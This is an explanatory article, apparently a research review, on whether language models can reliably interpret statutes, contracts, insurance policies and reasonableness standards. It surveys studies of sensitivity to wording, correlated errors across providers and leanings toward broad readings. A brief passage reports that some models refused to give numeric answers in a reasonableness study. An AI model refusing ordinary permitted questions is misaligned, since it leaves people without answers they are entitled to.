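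This time Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, ten times each, what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently defined it as requiring bodily contact or a physical device. Under those definitions, pointing a gun at the cashier probably did not qualify. Newsom nevertheless joined the court's ruling in full, and concluded that models may have "a valuable auxiliary role" alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

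So models from three providers agreed with one another and leaned against the court's conclusion. But all thirty queries used the same wording. The answers varied little when the question was repeated, but this doesn't show whether rewording it would change them.

### The case for asking a model

Newsom's main argument was that models should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because they train on far more text than any judge or dictionary editor has read. That text ranges from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads.

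The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had already made a fuller case for using models to interpret contracts in *Generative Interpretation* (2024). They argued that models could find ordinary meaning in context, estimate how ambiguous a text is, and fill gaps in an agreement. They thought the method only had to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfect. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein quote their claim that it is already "good enough for many cases" in which courts now use more expensive methods.

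In one test, Arbel and Hoffman gave models a whole loan agreement and asked how confident they were, from 0 to 100, that the borrower could repay early. Over many runs, the models clearly ruled out early repayment, but the court in the real case had found the agreement ambiguous, with more than one reasonable reading. Scher sees the models' confidence in such a case as a warning. But the court may have been too quick to find ambiguity, and the loan agreement alone can't show whether it was.

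Eric Martínez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* compared how judges, lawyers, laypeople and models understood disputed terms from decided cases. The models predicted the linguistic consensus about as well as judges had with dictionaries and canons (traditional rules of thumb for reading legal texts). According to *Prompting from the bench*, GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of Martínez's items, and on 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority.

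Whether 83% is good depends on what the models are compared with. Martínez compares them with real courts and finds them a useful supplement. *Prompting from the bench* argues that judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time and doesn't reliably indicate when. Both positions are reasonable, since a judge may misjudge ordinary usage just as often but has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal.

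### One policy in nine wordings

A model's agreement with laypeople is worth little if it depends on how someone phrases the question. *Prompting from the bench* tests for this dependence with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In an earlier study, 1,338 native English speakers in the United States had judged the same scenarios by answering yes, no or "can't decide", with about 30 people judging each one.

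In one scenario, Steve's car insurance covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages the GPS unit in the car, and he files a claim. The models read the policy and the facts, are told to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "accessory", and are then asked one of nine questions. All nine ask whether Steve is covered, but the answer that means "covered" varies from question to question.

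| Question | Answer that means "covered" | How often this wording went against the model's majority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered, yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is Steve covered, no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is Steve not covered? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that Steve is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that Steve is covered? | No | 61% |
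| Do you disagree that Steve is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
| A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | 39% |
| A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | 24% |

The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers 2,070 pairs of a model and a scenario (15 models and 138 scenarios). A model's majority answer on a scenario is the one it reached in at least five of the nine wordings. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as its first word, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

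All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only 9 of the 2,070 pairs, and GPT-4 accounted for 5 of those. Across all the models, 32% of answers went against the majority answer. Choosing each answer by coin toss would have produced about 36%.

Some models seem to have answered with little regard for the question. A model that always answered "yes", or "A" when given lettered options, would find Steve covered under five wordings of the question and not covered under four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 scenarios, as it would if it always answered this way.

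The double negative in "Do you disagree that Steve is not covered?" would confuse many people too, and the human respondents were never asked it. Leaving out hard wordings has only a limited effect. Without the four that most often produced answers against the majority, the remaining five still produced the same answer on only 33% of items.

The next table compares the models with people. A base model is trained only to predict text, while a tuned model is trained further to follow instructions. R², which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in people's answers across scenarios that is explained by a straight-line fit to the model's probabilities.

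| Model | Answers against its own majority | Best R² with human answers | Human majority predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18% | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 29% | 0.52 | 79% |
| Llama 70B, base | 33% | 0.25 | 69% |
| Ministral 8B, tuned | 30% | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 23% | 0.20 | 67% |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 35% | 0.18 | 64% |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 25% | 0.06 | 60% |
| Llama 3B, tuned | 38% | 0.06 | 59% |
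| Llama 1B, tuned | 44% | 0.01 | 38% |
| GPT-2 medium | 37% | 0.01 | 62% |

Larger Llama models matched people's answers better, and tuning improved the match for the larger ones. Only GPT-4 and the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama exceeded an R² of 0.5. These figures are generous because they use the wording that suited each model best, and the last column also uses the human answers to set the cut-off between "covered" and "not covered". Always guessing "covered" would have matched the human majority 61% of the time.

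With the plainest wording, Google's tuned Gemma answered that the policyholder was covered in 131 of the 138 scenarios, while Meta's tuned 8B Llama found coverage in none. The human majority favoured coverage in 84. Each model gave nearly the same answer whatever the facts, so it would be wrong to describe Gemma as generous to policyholders and Llama as strict. A comparison of providers on a handful of similar scenarios could easily miss this.

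GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage in a case where only 17% of people did. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". A bathtub is an internal source, but her claim is weak because paint isn't water. The researchers had added an instruction for the models to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", which may have steered GPT-4 towards the wrong phrase.

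Fourteen of the 15 models in this experiment had openly available weights, and the other, GPT-4, dates from 2023. The researchers chose models with little training beyond text prediction because Newsom's argument rests on how much text models are trained on. The results are strong evidence against that argument but much weaker evidence about the chatbots that judges use today. A follow-up that the researchers cite, by Petersen and colleagues (2026), found that GPT-5 with reasoning switched on was relatively steady across wordings but still diverged from people's judgments.

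### Paraphrases and findings of ambiguity

Jonathan Choi tested far more wordings of fewer questions in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took the five scenarios in Arbel and Hoffman's 2024 paper and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. Scher reports that GPT-4o sometimes gave one answer with complete confidence and then, after a slight rewording, gave the opposite answer just as confidently. *Prompting from the bench* points out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially. A few of these reversals may therefore have been responses to a different question.

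Choi also gave eight models identical questions about ordinary meaning. Their agreement score was 0.051, compared with 0.285 among 1,007 people. The human score is also low, which is unsurprising for terms that people litigate over, but the models' score was so close to zero that knowing one model's answer was almost no help in predicting another's. In *Deleon*, by contrast, three models gave Newsom much the same definition. Asking for a definition may hide disagreement about cases, since two models can define landscaping alike and still disagree about whether it includes installing a trampoline.

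Scher adapted Choi's method to eight Ninth Circuit decisions from 2023 to early 2025, using GPT-4 Turbo, another older model. For each case he put 100 paraphrases of the disputed question, to which the model had to reply with a number from 0 for "no" to 100 for "yes". He took the five likeliest numbers, *v*, and weighted each by its probability, *p*:

average confidence = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*₅*v*₅

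In effect, he treated an average near 0 or 100 as a finding that the text was clear, and one nearer the middle as a finding that it was ambiguous. But an average near the middle can come either from scores that are all near the middle or from scores split between the extremes. In a dispute over whether Amazon workers should be paid for time in security queues, the average was 66, and the court also found the law ambiguous. The individual scores, though, clustered around 0, 50 and 100, because GPT-4 Turbo often gave opposite answers with high confidence, depending on the paraphrase.

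By Scher's count, GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the court about whether the policy language was ambiguous in four of the eight cases. With a sample this small, the underlying rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 84%. The judges disagreed with one another about ambiguity in three of the eight cases.

Comparing only whether the model and the court found a text ambiguous also obscures how the model interpreted it. In *United States v. Paulson*, a tax statute made people liable if they "receive" estate property or "have" it on the date of death. The court applied the date only to "have", but GPT-4 Turbo overwhelmingly applied it to both verbs. This counts as a match because both treated the text as clear. Conversely, the question in *M&T Farms v. Federal Crop Insurance Corp.* was whether marketing and selling the partners' crops was "farming activity" under a federal crop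 insurance policy. GPT-4 Turbo answered yes with an average confidence of 98. The court called the term ambiguous and deferred to the insurance agency, which also answered yes, so this counts as a mismatch even though the result was the same.

The distinction still matters in private insurance because American courts commonly read an ambiguous policy against the insurer that wrote it. A policyholder whose lawyer relies on a model's confident answer of "not covered" might give up a claim that could have succeeded on the policy's ambiguity alone.

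### Whether the answers measure ordinary meaning

Better models may fix much of the sensitivity to wording, as the GPT-5 result suggests, but Grimmelman and colleagues argue that consistent answers would not be enough. Besides this "reliability gap", they describe an "epistemic gap", which concerns whether a method measures what its users think it measures. They compare it to a survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is. However carefully researchers ran the survey, it would measure only what those people believe, not the sun's temperature.

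Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, direct a similar objection at Newsom's argument from scale. They reject four assumptions as myths:

- training text reflects how people naturally use language
- companies optimise chatbots to make correct statements about ordinary language
- chatbots can accurately summarise patterns in the text that they trained on
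- chatbots are less biased than traditional tools

*Prompting from the bench*, which shares two authors with that article, suggests that a chatbot asked what "landscaping" means is probably drawing on what people have written about the word, in dictionaries, textbooks and online discussions, rather than surveying how they use it. If so, Newsom may have received a blend of the kinds of definition he had just found inadequate.

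Waldon and colleagues also show that very small changes to a judge's question can reverse a chatbot's answer. They searched for such changes, so their result doesn't show how common reversals are, but each side in a lawsuit has a good reason to search for them too. They advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal text means. They suggest that judges instead use chatbots to find arguments that everyone has overlooked, and that they try several models and prompts.

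Grimmelman and colleagues also object on grounds of legitimacy. A judge's opinion normally shows that someone worked from the legal materials to the conclusion. A model can produce equally persuasive prose without that work, so persuasive prose no longer shows that anyone reasoned well. The split appeals support this objection, since an expert found sound analysis in pairs of answers that reached opposite results.

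They doubt, too, that any experiment could prove a model right, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning".

### Contracts with a clause removed

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) respond in *Generative Gap Filling* by creating a ground truth. They took real contracts, hid a clause, described a dispute that the clause would resolve, and asked readers to choose among four outcomes. They could then mark the answers against the hidden clause.

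In one of the three main contracts, a tea company agreed to buy all its bottles from one supplier. In the invented dispute, the company wrote that it expected to need about 110,000 extra bottles for a marketing campaign. The supplier made them and stored them for months, and then the company refused to take them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock it held because of "a purchase order or forecast", so the company had to pay. The other two contracts concerned an agent's commission on a cancelled concert and a law firm's fee after its client settled without telling the firm.

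The readers were 465 laypeople, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six of the best models available when the study began. Each model ran 20 times. Guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

| Readers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Laypeople | 55% |
| Lawyers and judges | 59% |
| Six models | 88% |
| Models, without the contract | 68% |
| Models, with the contract rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |

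Claude Opus 4.6 answered every question correctly, while GLM 5.1, from China, managed 70%. The others fell in between. On a larger set of 119 recent commercial contracts, the models scored 87% overall, and the gap between providers narrowed to a range of 84% to 92%. Memorization can't explain these scores, because 112 of the 119 contracts were too recent for the two models with published training cut-offs to have seen, and those models were no less accurate on them.

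It is less clear how much the models learned from the contracts. On the bottle and law-firm disputes, they did as well with only the contract's title and a description of the dispute as they did with the contract itself. Withholding the text lowered accuracy only on the concert contract, from over 90% to about chance. That contract nearly stated the answer in another section: "A cancellation does not affect the right of Agency to Commission." It did not say how much commission the agency would keep, or what would happen if the agency were grossly negligent. Only 32% of lay readers chose correctly, so many apparently missed the sentence. Finding it takes diligence, which is valuable in a long contract but isn't the same as resolving a doubt.

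In another test, Arbel and Hoffman asked models yes-or-no questions about disputes that models tended to get wrong without the contract. Adding the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, about the same as random guessing.

Among the 119 contracts, the models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the market or legal default, and 60% of the time when it departed from that default. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, and experts might have sorted some differently. Arbel and Hoffman add that 60% still beats every human group, but the human readers scored 55% to 59% on a different set of questions. They never saw these unusual contracts or the rewritten ones, so nobody knows how they would have done on them.

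The models also tended to get the same contracts wrong. All six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts, and all six were wrong on the same five. If each had been right 87% of the time independently, all six would have been right on about 52, and they would have been extremely unlikely to all miss even one. On two of the five, they chose the same wrong answer. The average correlation between their errors was 0.54, close to the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found outside the law for models from three providers. The errors overlap partly because some contracts are harder than others. Still, consulting a second provider's model offers little protection against error when the parties have agreed to something unusual.

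### From a hidden clause to a disputed word

Predicting a missing clause is a different task from deciding what a clause covers. In *Snell*, the two sides disagreed about whether the word "landscaping" in the policy covered a trampoline. A model could correctly predict a deleted "landscaping" every time and still be no better at deciding whether the word covers a trampoline.

In the bottle contract, the models usually worked out that the tea company had to pay. Arbel and Hoffman then asked what price the supplier could charge. The hidden clause let the supplier choose between the current price and the cost of materials plus storage. All 84 runs that had answered the main question correctly got this one wrong, and 81 of them chose the fixed price listed elsewhere in the contract. The models had worked out the general idea of the clause but not its terms, which are often what lawsuits are about.

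Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that parties sometimes leave a point vague because they disagree about it but want to sign anyway, in which case there is no shared intention to recover. They also accept that disputes with predictable answers tend to settle, so the contested questions that reach a judge are probably harder than an average hidden clause. The study is therefore good evidence that models can predict conventional terms, but much weaker evidence that they can resolve disputes that competent lawyers would fight over.

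Arbel and Hoffman chose terms that two parties had negotiated and asked what those parties had agreed. Most insurance policyholders, however, accept the insurer's standard wording without negotiating. If the legal question is what an ordinary reader would take "landscaping" to mean, recovering what the drafter wrote doesn't answer it. Surveys of ordinary readers come closer, but GPT-5 still fell short when compared with them, even after its answers had become fairly consistent.

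Arbel and Hoffman propose that future contracts include a "choice of model" clause specifying the model, the version and the method of questioning. This would stop each side from choosing a model or prompt that favours it once a dispute arises. They warn that naming several models would not provide independent checks, because the models' errors are strongly correlated. The chosen model's answer would have authority because both sides had agreed to use that model, whether or not the answer was right. That justification is much weaker when the policyholder had no say in which model the insurer wrote into the policy.

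## Broad and narrow readings of the same rule

Two readers can agree on what every word of a rule means and still disagree about how broadly it applies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured this disagreement among five models. The rules were 56 principles for how a chatbot should behave, rather than statutes. The researchers took them from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023 and rewrote each as a command, such as "Your response must not be threatening or aggressive."

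The cases were real exchanges between people and chatbots. Each judge model read a rule, a user's message and the chatbot's response, then answered yes or no to whether the response complied. The judges were two Qwen models from Alibaba, two Gemma models from Google and Llama 3.3 from Meta. All five have openly available weights and are well behind today's frontier. Each judge gave only its most probable answer, once per case, so the study did not measure whether a judge's answers would vary if it were asked again.

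### From split votes to entropy

The simplest measure is the share of cases without consensus, meaning that at least one of the five models disagreed with the rest. It exceeded half for 20 of the 56 rules. But it treats a vote of four to one the same as a vote of three to two, so He and colleagues also used entropy, which rises as a vote gets closer. If *p* is the share of judges answering yes,

entropy = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

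A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 and an even split has an entropy of 1. With five judges, a four-to-one vote gives 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or 0.72, and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97. A rule with one unanimous case, one four-to-one case and one three-to-two case would average (0 + 0.72 + 0.97)/3, or 0.56.

The table shows the two most disputed rules and two of the least disputed. The last column gives an estimate of how often two models picked at random from the panel would disagree. A four-to-one vote means that four of the ten possible pairs disagree, and a three-to-two vote means that six do.

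| The response must… | Cases without consensus | Average entropy | Estimated disagreement between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 94% | 0.81 | 48% |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 86% | 0.75 | 45% |
| discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 24% | not given | 10–14% |
| respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 21% | not given | 8–13% |

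On the equality rule, two models disagreed about as often as two coin tosses would.

The same entropy formula can measure how much one model's answers depend on its method of interpretation. He et al. gave Qwen2.5 twelve interpretive strategies in turn. "Narrow", their version of textualism, tells the model to apply the words as written without guessing at their purpose. "Broad", their version of purposivism, tells it to serve the purpose even if that means departing from the literal text. The other ten come from canons in a handbook by Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, such as the canon that a list excludes whatever it leaves out. If the model answers yes under seven strategies and no under five, the entropy is 0.98.

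On the equality rule, this entropy peaked at 0.03, the lowest peak of all 56 rules. Qwen2.5 gave nearly the same answers whether its strategy relied on the rule's words or its purposes, although the five models split on almost every case.

The split more likely comes from responses that don't touch on the rule's subject. Most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with equality, and a response that fixes a spreadsheet formula doesn't "clearly recognise" any right. A strict judge will mark that response as breaking the rule, while a relaxed one will treat the rule as not applicable. Anthropic's original principles were used to pick the better of two responses, so a response never had to satisfy them on its own. Rewriting them as absolute duties probably created some of the disagreement that the study measured.

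The study's redrafted rules support this explanation. The torture rule had an entropy of 0.27 across the twelve strategies. Entropy fell to 0.03 with a revised version that said only that a response must not promote or condone such things, a requirement that silence clearly satisfies.

A bad rule can easily produce consistent judgments, however. One automated method kept whichever redraft produced the least disagreement. It turned a duty to minimise long-term risks to humanity into a duty to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can agree on how to apply the new rule because almost no response complies with it. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had changed.

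### Which way the models lean

To find a model's default lean, He and colleagues kept only the cases in which it answered differently under Narrow and Broad. They then checked which of those two answers matched the one it gave with no strategy to follow. A match with Broad counts as +1 and a match with Narrow as −1, and the lean is the average. A model that matched Broad in 70 of 100 such cases would have a lean of +0.4.

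All five models leaned towards Broad on average, some more strongly than others, though the study plots these leans without printing their values. Broad readings dominated for the rules on minimising existential risks and on supporting life and liberty, but most models leaned towards Narrow on the rule against toxic, racist and sexist responses and the rule against offending non-western cultural traditions.

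A tendency to find that responses comply could explain the models' readings of all four rules, and it is a simpler explanation than purposivism by default. A recipe does nothing to minimise existential risk, so it fails a duty to minimise that risk when the duty is read literally but passes when it is read for its purpose. A ban on offensive content is often more lenient when read literally, since a response may contain no offensive words but still cause the harm that the ban was meant to prevent. A lean towards "yes" would therefore look Broad for duties and Narrow for bans. Counting each model's yes answers separately for duties and bans would help to test this.

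The labels are also awkward for lawyers. In the park example, the textualist bans the war memorial truck and the purposivist lets it in, so reading for purpose narrows the ban. One of the strategies that best matched the models' default answers, applying general words in their full generality, comes from the textualists Scalia and Garner.

### Giving every model the same strategy

If models disagree because they use different methods, giving all of them the same method should make their answers more similar. To test this, He and colleagues used the five rules with the highest entropy, with 5,000 cases for each.

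| The response must… | No strategy | All Narrow | All Broad | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clearly recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
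| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Averaged over the five rules, Narrow lowered entropy by 13% and Broad by 12%, compared with 14% for all twelve strategies. Picking the best strategy for each rule in hindsight gives reductions of 25% to 33%, but nobody knows in advance which strategy that will be. A few strategies slightly increased disagreement. Most of the disagreement therefore remained even with a shared method, and textualist judges also disagree with one another. Lawyers also have to choose between canons that conflict. *Traditional and Computational Canons* covers 180 disputes in which a judge had preferred one canon to another. About three quarters of the lawyers and laypeople in its experiment tended to favour the same reading, and the court had chosen that reading in four out of five cases.

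Newer models change their answers when told how a particular judge thinks. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* gave ten models from five providers the facts and central question of each of 110 divided US Supreme Court cases. Without further guidance, the models agreed with the Court in 77% to 97% of cases, compared with about half in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test. The rulings are famous, so the models may well have recalled them.

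The researchers then asked the models to answer as one unnamed justice, described only by fourteen scores for legal philosophy drawn from that justice's earlier opinions. When the justice had dissented, Claude Opus 5 gave the dissenter's answer 49% of the time, up from 3% without the description. The share rose from 5% to 53% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 5% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The description also led to some wrong answers when the justice had written for the Court, with Claude Opus 5's accuracy falling from 97% to 82%. Still, the same description of a judge's philosophy evidently changes the answers of some providers' models much more than others.

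### Whether models can tell the canons apart

A shared strategy can help only if the models understand it. In *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*, Ringe (2026) used 28 decisions of the German Federal Constitutional Court to test a related skill, recognising which interpretive canon a court is using. German lawyers traditionally distinguish four canons, and Ringe's definitions of them follow the jurist Karl Larenz.

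The models judged one sentence at a time, and Ringe scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that contain the argument in question. Recall is the share of sentences containing that argument that the model flags.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 30 sentences argue from purpose, and a model flags 40 sentences, 24 of them correctly. Its precision is 60%, its recall is 80%, and its F1 is 69 on a scale of 0 to 100. Because a quarter of the test sentences argued from purpose, a model that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 40.

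| Canon | What the argument relies on | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | General usage, or the statute's own special usage | 87 | 78 | 79 | 84 |
| Systematic | Context, including other provisions | 70 | 64 | 48 | 56 |
| Historical | What the legislature intended | 62 | 62 | 73 | 65 |
| Objective-teleological | The structure of the subject and its underlying principles, apart from the legislature's intent | 74 | 72 | 67 | 73 |

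These scores are for instructions that Ringe wrote by hand. Across those and a second set that was improved automatically, the four models' mean scores ranged from 70.4 to 79.2. But those means cover seven tasks, and every model scored above 93 on an easy one, spotting statements that the court had taken from precedent. On the four canons alone, the means ranged from about 65 to 77. No model was consistently best, and small differences in score mean little because the final test had only about 30 positive sentences per canon.

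Models tended to label an argument grammatical if it contained the German word for "wording" and systematic if it cited a second provision, but neither clue is reliable. In one decision, the court considered whether an "electoral act" under section 37 of the Federal Electoral Act ends on the evening of the main election. It pointed out that section 46 refers to a "redetermination" of the result. This argument quotes a word, but it is systematic because it uses section 46 to interpret section 37.

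One doctoral researcher supplied all the correct labels, so nobody knows how often a second lawyer would have chosen the same ones. Recognising a court's argument is also different from making one. Even so, a user who asks for a systematic reading should probably explain what that involves.

### From chatbot rules to statutes

Chatbot rules are in some ways a poor model for statutes. A statute usually defines its terms, belongs to a larger body of law and gathers interpretations over time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) sets out the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's view that many rules have a clear core and vague edges. Most everyday applications fall in the core, and precedent gradually clarifies the rest. Models should therefore agree more about a random case under a settled statute than about a random chat under a one-sentence duty to benefit humanity. The study's narrower rules, such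 as the ones against threats and medical advice, were among the least sensitive to interpretive strategy, which hints at this pattern. The same expectation doesn't extend to disputed statutory cases, because disputes tend to arise at a rule's vague edges.

A model's tendency on one kind of rule may not carry over to another. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four older models which rules a computer could check mechanically. GPT-4o was the least likely of the four to say that regulatory text could be checked this way, but the most likely to say so of rules for AI agents.

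In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, the most direct test on real statutes, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine models from nine providers turn ten provisions of European Union law into decision trees. In each tree, yes-or-no conditions joined by "and", "or" and their negations lead to one legal result. Software then searched each pair of trees for combinations of facts that gave different results.

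Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits systems that infer people's race from biometric data, with an exception that mentions both lawfully acquired data and law enforcement. One tree might exempt any police use, and another only police use of lawfully acquired data. The trees differ on one of the four combinations of those two facts, police use of data that was not lawfully acquired.

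Vernie and Grabmair had Claude Opus 4.6 turn such combinations into stories. In this one, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from faces. The trees by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibit the system, while those by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allow it. DeepSeek's tree did not contain this fork. Human readers also disagree about the exception's wording. The European Commission's guidelines treat law enforcement as one example within a single exception, while civil-society groups argue that the text supports a narrower reading.

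Vernie and Grabmair consider one of the differences an error rather than a matter of interpretation. Under EU consumer law, a contract term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually, and the business has to prove any negotiation it claims. Kimi's tree also required the consumer to show that the business had drafted the term in advance. In a story about a gym that capped its liability for injuries at €500, Kimi's tree therefore upheld the cap, while Claude's and GLM's struck it down. Vernie and Grabmair's method can't detect an error that all the models share.

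About half of the 304 pairs of trees similar enough to compare differed on at least one combination of facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's trees differed in 71% of their pairs and Qwen 3.5's in 32%. One far-fetched combination is enough to make a pair count as different, so these percentages don't measure how often models disagree about cases. They don't measure quality either, since a model can be right when the others disagree with it.

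Each model wrote each tree only once, so some of the differences may come from variation between runs. The models also saw only the text of the article, without the guidelines, related articles or court rulings that a lawyer would consult. Nobody asked them directly about the police system, and GPT-5.4 might answer that question differently from what its tree implies.

No published experiment seems to have put disputed tax provisions to several providers' models in this way. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) comes closest. It gave OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 tax-avoidance schemes and the statutes and rulings behind them. The schemes only arguably work, but each comes with an extra step that would clearly make it fail, which gives the researchers a definite answer to test for. Vals AI's *tax agent bench* also scores answers as right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 77.64%,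 followed by Claude Opus 5 at 75.06% and GLM 5.3 at 73.09%. As with *LegalBench*, these totals don't measure how often the models agree.

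## What counts as reasonable

Many legal standards depend on what is "reasonable", for example how soon a grocery store must clean up a spill. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, put 25 such questions to 26 models from six providers and to 500 people. Each question asked for a number, which makes it possible to measure how far the models' typical answer is from people's and how much answers vary within each group.

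### Asking for a number

Thirteen of the questions came from an earlier survey by the legal scholar Kevin Tobia, who found that the amount people call reasonable tends to fall between what they consider average and ideal. The twelve new questions included how long police may track a suspect by GPS without a warrant and how many dating partners a divorced parent may introduce to a ten-year-old in a year. About half of the 500 people gave reasonable amounts and the rest gave ideal ones, so the comparison with models uses answers from roughly 250 people. Participants were instructed to imagine a legal setting and not to consult outside sources.

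The models came from Meta, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI. They received the same instructions and were also told to give only a number, without any reasoning. Each model answered every question 20 times at temperature 1, which lets its answers vary, for a total of 520 answers per question. All the models date from 2024 or 2025. The best of them, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the frontier, and some, such as GPT-4.1 nano, were small even then.

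The researchers removed extreme answers from both groups, along with model answers that contained no usable number. In an earlier draft, Patel and colleagues list refusals and answers given as ranges among those they removed. Only 392 of the 520 model answers remained for the question of how many days a business may take to accept a contract. The published counts don't separate refusals from outliers, so they don't show how often models declined to answer, which may be the response closest to a lawyer's when a question gives no facts.

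### Differences in pattern, spread and direction

The study used three tests to detect different ways in which the human and model answers could differ. The Brown–Forsythe test detects a difference in spread by comparing how far answers typically lie from their own group's median. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detects any difference in the overall pattern. For every possible figure, it compares the share of people who answered at or below that figure with the share of model answers that did, and reports the largest gap. On the hourly fee that a charity should pay its lawyers, that gap was 75 percentage points. The Brunner–Munzel test detects whether one group tends to give higher numbers. It estimates how often a randomly chosen model answer would exceed a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half, so 50% means that neither group tends higher.

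The models' answers differed significantly from people's in overall pattern on 23 of the 25 questions, in spread on 20 and in direction on 19. The only two questions with no significant difference of any kind were how long a building project may run late and how many inappropriate comments a co-worker may make before someone should report them. Most of the differences were moderate, though. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap reached 50 points on only four questions, and the models' answers mostly stayed within the range of people's answers. Patel and colleagues conclude that models track human judgments fairly well.

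The tests treat repeated answers from one model as independent, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's margins of error do, so the differences look more certain than they are. Some of the models are also closely related, such as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

A significant difference in spread also doesn't always mean the models agreed more than people did. For 22 of the questions, the paper gives the typical distance of answers from their group's median. The models' answers clustered more tightly on 13 of these, people's answers did on five, and the two groups tied on four.

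### Twenty-four hours and ninety days

Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering for maintenance or repairs, nearly every model said 24 hours. The published statistics suggest that this was a popular answer among people too. Suppose every model answer had been exactly 24. Let *b* be the share of people who gave less than 24 hours and *e* the share who gave exactly 24. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of 44 points would then be the share who wanted longer notice, and the Brunner–Munzel figure of 32% would equal *b* plus half of *e*:

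*b* + *e* = 0.56

*b* + *e*/2 = 0.32

So about 48% of people would have said 24 hours, 44% would have wanted more and 8% would have accepted less. The real shares will differ a little because a few model answers weren't 24 hours. Still, the models seem to have given the most common human answer nearly every time. A tenant can learn what is typical from that answer, but a landlord won't learn from it that several jurors might expect longer notice.

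The median answer to how many days the government may detain an immigrant in order to deport them was 10 for people and 90 for models. A random model answer would exceed a random human one about 94% of the time. On this question, the models' answers were more spread out than the human ones. Half of the model answers were either 30 days or fewer, or 150 or more, while half of the human answers fell between 2 and 18 days.

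This scatter could come from instability or from differences between models. The 20 repeated answers make it possible to tell, since

total variance = average variance within each model + variance between the models' averages

The paper pools the models' answers to each question and doesn't report this breakdown.

The 90-day figure may well come from a statute. Federal law generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and in 2001 the Supreme Court treated six months of detention after such an order as presumptively reasonable. California law likewise presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. Patel and colleagues think the training data is unlikely to contain answers to reasonableness questions the way it contains a senator's minimum age. For these two questions, though, it probably contains something close to an answer, and the models may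 have recalled a related rule instead of making their own judgment.

### Leaning towards government and business

The models' answers tended to give the government more leeway than people's did, and perhaps companies too.

| Question | Median, people | Median, models | Typical distance from median, people | Typical distance from median, models | Chance that a model's answer is higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
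| Length of a traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 66% |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 79% |
| GPS tracking without a warrant (weeks)* | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 62% |
| Detention before deportation (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 | 94% |
| Car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% | 5 points | 2 points | 17% |
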